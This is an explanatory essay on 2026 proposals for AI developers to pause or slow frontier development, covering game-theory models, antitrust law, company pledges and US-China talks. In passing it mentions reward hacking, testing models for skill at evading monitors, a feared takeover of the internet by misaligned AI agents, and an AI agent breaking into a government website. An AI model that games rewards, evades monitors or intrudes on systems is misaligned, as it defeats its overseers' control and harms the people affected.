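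Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which risks reward hacking. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another point from Anthropic, that developers could spend the wait finding better ways to train and then move faster once the limit rose.

Kaplan favors a combination of measures over a single limit. Developers would test finished models for general ability and for skill at evading monitors, and would track how much AI is speeding up their research. They would also host embedded auditors and wait before using a new model to build its successor. An outsider with access to a model could repeat the ability tests, but the waiting period is much harder to check because a breach would appear only in the developer's own usage logs.

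## Does restraint hold better when each promise depends on the others?

Under a conditional promise, a developer agrees to hold back as long as named rivals do the same. This protects it from the worst outcome of the race, in which it stops and they don't, so it can promise more restraint than it would alone. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Four months later it said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

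If Anthropic promises to stop when OpenAI stops, and OpenAI promises to stop when Anthropic stops, both can race forever without breaking their promises. For these promises to produce any restraint, the companies need a common date for stopping or an outsider who announces that the conditions are met. Each company also needs a way to see whether the other has stopped.

### The two-thirds threshold

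In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer got a better result by racing, whatever its rival did. Even a developer that fully believed its rival's promise had a reason to race, because it would score 5 instead of 3. Conditional promises solve this problem only if somebody enforces them.

They have a better chance if developers fear the race enough to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The payoffs here are again invented:

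| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Developer races | T = 3 | P = 2 |

If the rival holds back, the developer does best to hold back too, and if the rival races, it does best to race. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth

4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p,

and racing is worth

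3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. Two developers that both want mutual restraint will still race if each sees only a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, and the agreement fails if even one of them races. The chance that all four hold back is about 66 percent, just below the threshold.

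Verification makes a rival's promise easier to believe and reduces the harm if the promise is false. If the developer could detect a breach within weeks and start racing again, it might get 1 instead of 0 when its rival cheats. The threshold would then fall from two thirds to one half.

Talk alone helps less than one might expect. A developer that has secretly decided to race still wants its rival to hold back, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. A developer therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

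### Which game are the developers in?

Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. Each developer believes that it gains by defecting, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes their argument and adds that each developer may keep going because it thinks it is more careful than its competitors. Felstead also mentions the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. That result fits a coordination game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in a coordination game nobody stops without expecting the others to stop.

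In his September essay, Amodei describes something closer to a coordination game. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, and thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that developers could do this research without losing commercial advantage if they slowed down together.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." On that view, Anthropic would still prefer to race while others held back.

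A large enough risk of disaster would change a developer's mind about racing. Suppose, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that racing alone brings a chance d of a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing, while mutual restraint is safe. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − d) on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint only if d is more than 40 percent. Most people would find a 10 percent chance of catastrophe appalling, but a developer that put the chance at 10 percent would still want to race, because it counts only its own loss.

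### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether promises backed by penalties would make an AI race safer. In its model, two teams race for about 100 rounds. A team that develops safely pays 1 each round and moves one step. A team that develops unsafely pays nothing and, in the main example, moves 1.5 steps. The teams share a small income along the way, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe winner has gained.

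If the risk of disaster is below one third, two unsafe teams earn more on average than two safe ones, because they finish 1.5 times as fast. If the risk is above about 78 percent, teams learn to be safe without any help. Between those levels, all of them would be better off if everyone were safe, but they drift toward unsafe development.

Han and colleagues then let teams commit to safety before the race, but the commitment takes effect only if both teams accept it. Some teams keep the commitment and punish a partner that breaks it, some keep it but never punish, and some accept it and then cheat. Others refuse it and develop either safely or unsafely. A punished team loses one step per round, and the punisher loses 0.3 steps in one version and a full step in another. The simulation has 100 teams, which tend to copy strategies that do well.

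In the lower part of the middle range of risk, teams that sign, keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate. They succeed largely because they race against anyone who refuses to sign, so a refuser can't exploit them. At higher risks, teams that are safe without any agreement take over. At risks below one third, most teams refuse to sign and race openly, which the researchers consider the best outcome. If the rules instead punished all unsafe development, penalties that were effective and easy to impose would discourage this racing too.

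The penalties have to be effective. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some teams that sign and then cheat can survive. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty, but halving the penalty makes it less effective in the middle range.

People outside the race should worry about what counts as beneficial in this model. A disaster harms only the unsafe team, so a race with a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as worthwhile. If the public were also harmed, the acceptable risk would be much lower. In the model, a team can also see its partner cheating and slow it down. Anthropic can't slow OpenAI's research, though a court or a chip supplier might. The teams learn by copying what worked in earlier races, but AI developers may get only one race.

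### What developers offered in 2026

Anthropic's June statement came at the end of an essay by the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, on AI that designs its own successors. As Felstead recounts, the institute expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause for a while if its closest competitors did the same and could prove it. This is a prediction, which is weaker than a promise, and its condition requires verification systems that do not yet exist. According to the essay, a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Regardless of what its rivals did, Anthropic undertook only to organize conversations about coordination.

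On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories recommended a policy but did not commit their companies to anything. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools and the decision to use them.

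Amodei's September plan had three steps. In the first, he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The second would require the leading developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third would require governments to coordinate worldwide. Amodei implied that Anthropic would accept limits on pace but gave no figure for them. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

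*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that he also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that rivals review one another's models before release. Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. None of these replies, as reported, specified how much the company would slow down if the others did.

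In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Without waiting for the law or its rivals, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model to build others. OpenAI recommended that the whole industry adopt limits based on perplexity.

| Offer | Promised regardless of rivals | Conditional on rivals | Only recommended |
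|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Conversations about coordination | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Ways to verify a pause |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July | Nothing | Nothing | Government tools for slowing AI |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators | Limits on pace, with no figure | A legal duty on rivals to admit evaluators, global coordination |
| Altman's reply | Embedded evaluators | Nothing specific | Federal safety rules, shared standards |
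| Musk's reply | Nothing | Nothing | Review of models by rivals |
| Amodei, November | A delay of at least six weeks, the 14-day wait | Nothing specific | A law with speed limits |

The conditional offers are the most valuable but the least detailed. A rival that wanted to accept Anthropic's June offer would not know how long it had to stop, which developers had to join or what proof Anthropic would accept. The unconditional promises are much more precise, but even the largest of them delays only one stage of training, and only by weeks.

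The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They can use these meetings to work out the details missing from the accord, but a standard for controls and audits is easier to agree on than a date for stopping.

### Can rivals legally agree to pause?

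American competition law may prevent AI developers from agreeing to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

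Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but much larger if the companies formally agree to do so. They could instead each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

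The features that make a pause believable also make it legally dangerous. A duty to notify rivals, a system of inspection and a penalty for cheating are evidence that the companies have an agreement. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce safety commitments, but in the United States such a contract might give prosecutors the evidence they need for a case against the companies.

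The companies could argue that their pause protects the public. Engineers made a similar argument for their profession's ban on competitive bidding, saying the ban prevented dangerously poor work. The Supreme Court rejected it as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing.

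Amodei wants the government to remove the antitrust obstacle. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. The two are partly talking about different steps. OpenAI can admit evaluators, delay its own model, or publish its safety methods for others to copy without consulting anyone. A binding agreement with Anthropic to stop on the same day would require coordination, which could raise antitrust concerns.

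Congress could settle the question by requiring every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will do so soon. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and the FTC are consulting on new guidance for cooperation between competitors, and they could use it to explain when they would judge a pause on its merits. Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, so that companies can't use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

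### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Companies in the lead have an obvious interest in the race stopping while they are ahead. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a version of this charge well before the September plan, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to 404 Media. Regulatory capture means that an industry or company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming startups.

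Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. But while Sacks fears that Anthropic will bring about too much regulation, Karpf fears that the industry will end up regulating itself, and would rather see the FTC hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

A proposal can benefit its author and still make everyone safer, so the design of the limit matters more than the author's motive in deciding whether to accept it. If every developer halves its pace, a rival six months behind will need a year to reach the leader's present position. A fixed ceiling on ability shrinks the lead, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. OpenAI's perplexity limit would be a ceiling, at least until the companies raised it. A leader that accepts a ceiling gives up part of its lead, which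 makes its concern about safety more believable.

The charge also points to a practical problem, because a company that expects to remain second may refuse to stop. Suppose that in the coordination game this company gets only 2.5 from mutual restraint but 3 from racing alone. It will then race whatever the leader does. The leader can foresee this and will race too. Both end up with 2, although each would have done better if both had stopped. To get the second company to agree, the leader may have to offer it something, such as a ceiling that lets it catch up.

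### Developers outside the agreement

Developers that never joined the accord are also a problem for any pause. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, and no Chinese developer signed it.

Members of an agreement can hold back for roughly as long as their lead over outsiders lasts, which will be shorter if the outsiders speed up. The outsiders' progress may also depend on the members' models. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, a pause in American releases would also slow some of the companies that are behind, because they would have no newer American models to copy.

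Amodei would combine pacing with strict controls on exports to China, including the advanced chips needed for training. This might preserve the American lead long enough for a slowdown, but it makes China less likely to join one. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China has objected to measures that restrict its ability to catch up. Like the second-place company, China has little reason to accept a freeze.

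### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments discussed an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and formally set one up when Xi came to Washington in September. According to the White House summary quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits." The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms.

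If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might think it was under attack. An alert channel could prevent that misunderstanding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides could set up such a channel before they trust each other, as long as they recognize that they share some vulnerabilities.

It is not yet clear how the channel will work. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Earlier channels have failed when needed, as in the 2023 balloon incident.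 In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

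This comes closest to a promise of restraint, because it rules something out. But no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also described it in two ways in the same interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An AI system that chose its own target in a small border clash would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version includes a way to check compliance or limits how powerful a model either country may build.

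Neither the dialogue nor the alert channel prohibits any act. Both governments could report every accident promptly while their companies raced as fast as they could. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." The former officials in Kimmel's poll were similarly doubtful about most topics.

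Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the alert plan also leaves out the private companies that build the models. A government can't warn another about a break-in it hasn't heard of. If OpenAI's agent had got into a Chinese government website instead of an Australian one, an alert channel between Washington and Beijing would have been useless until OpenAI told Washington.
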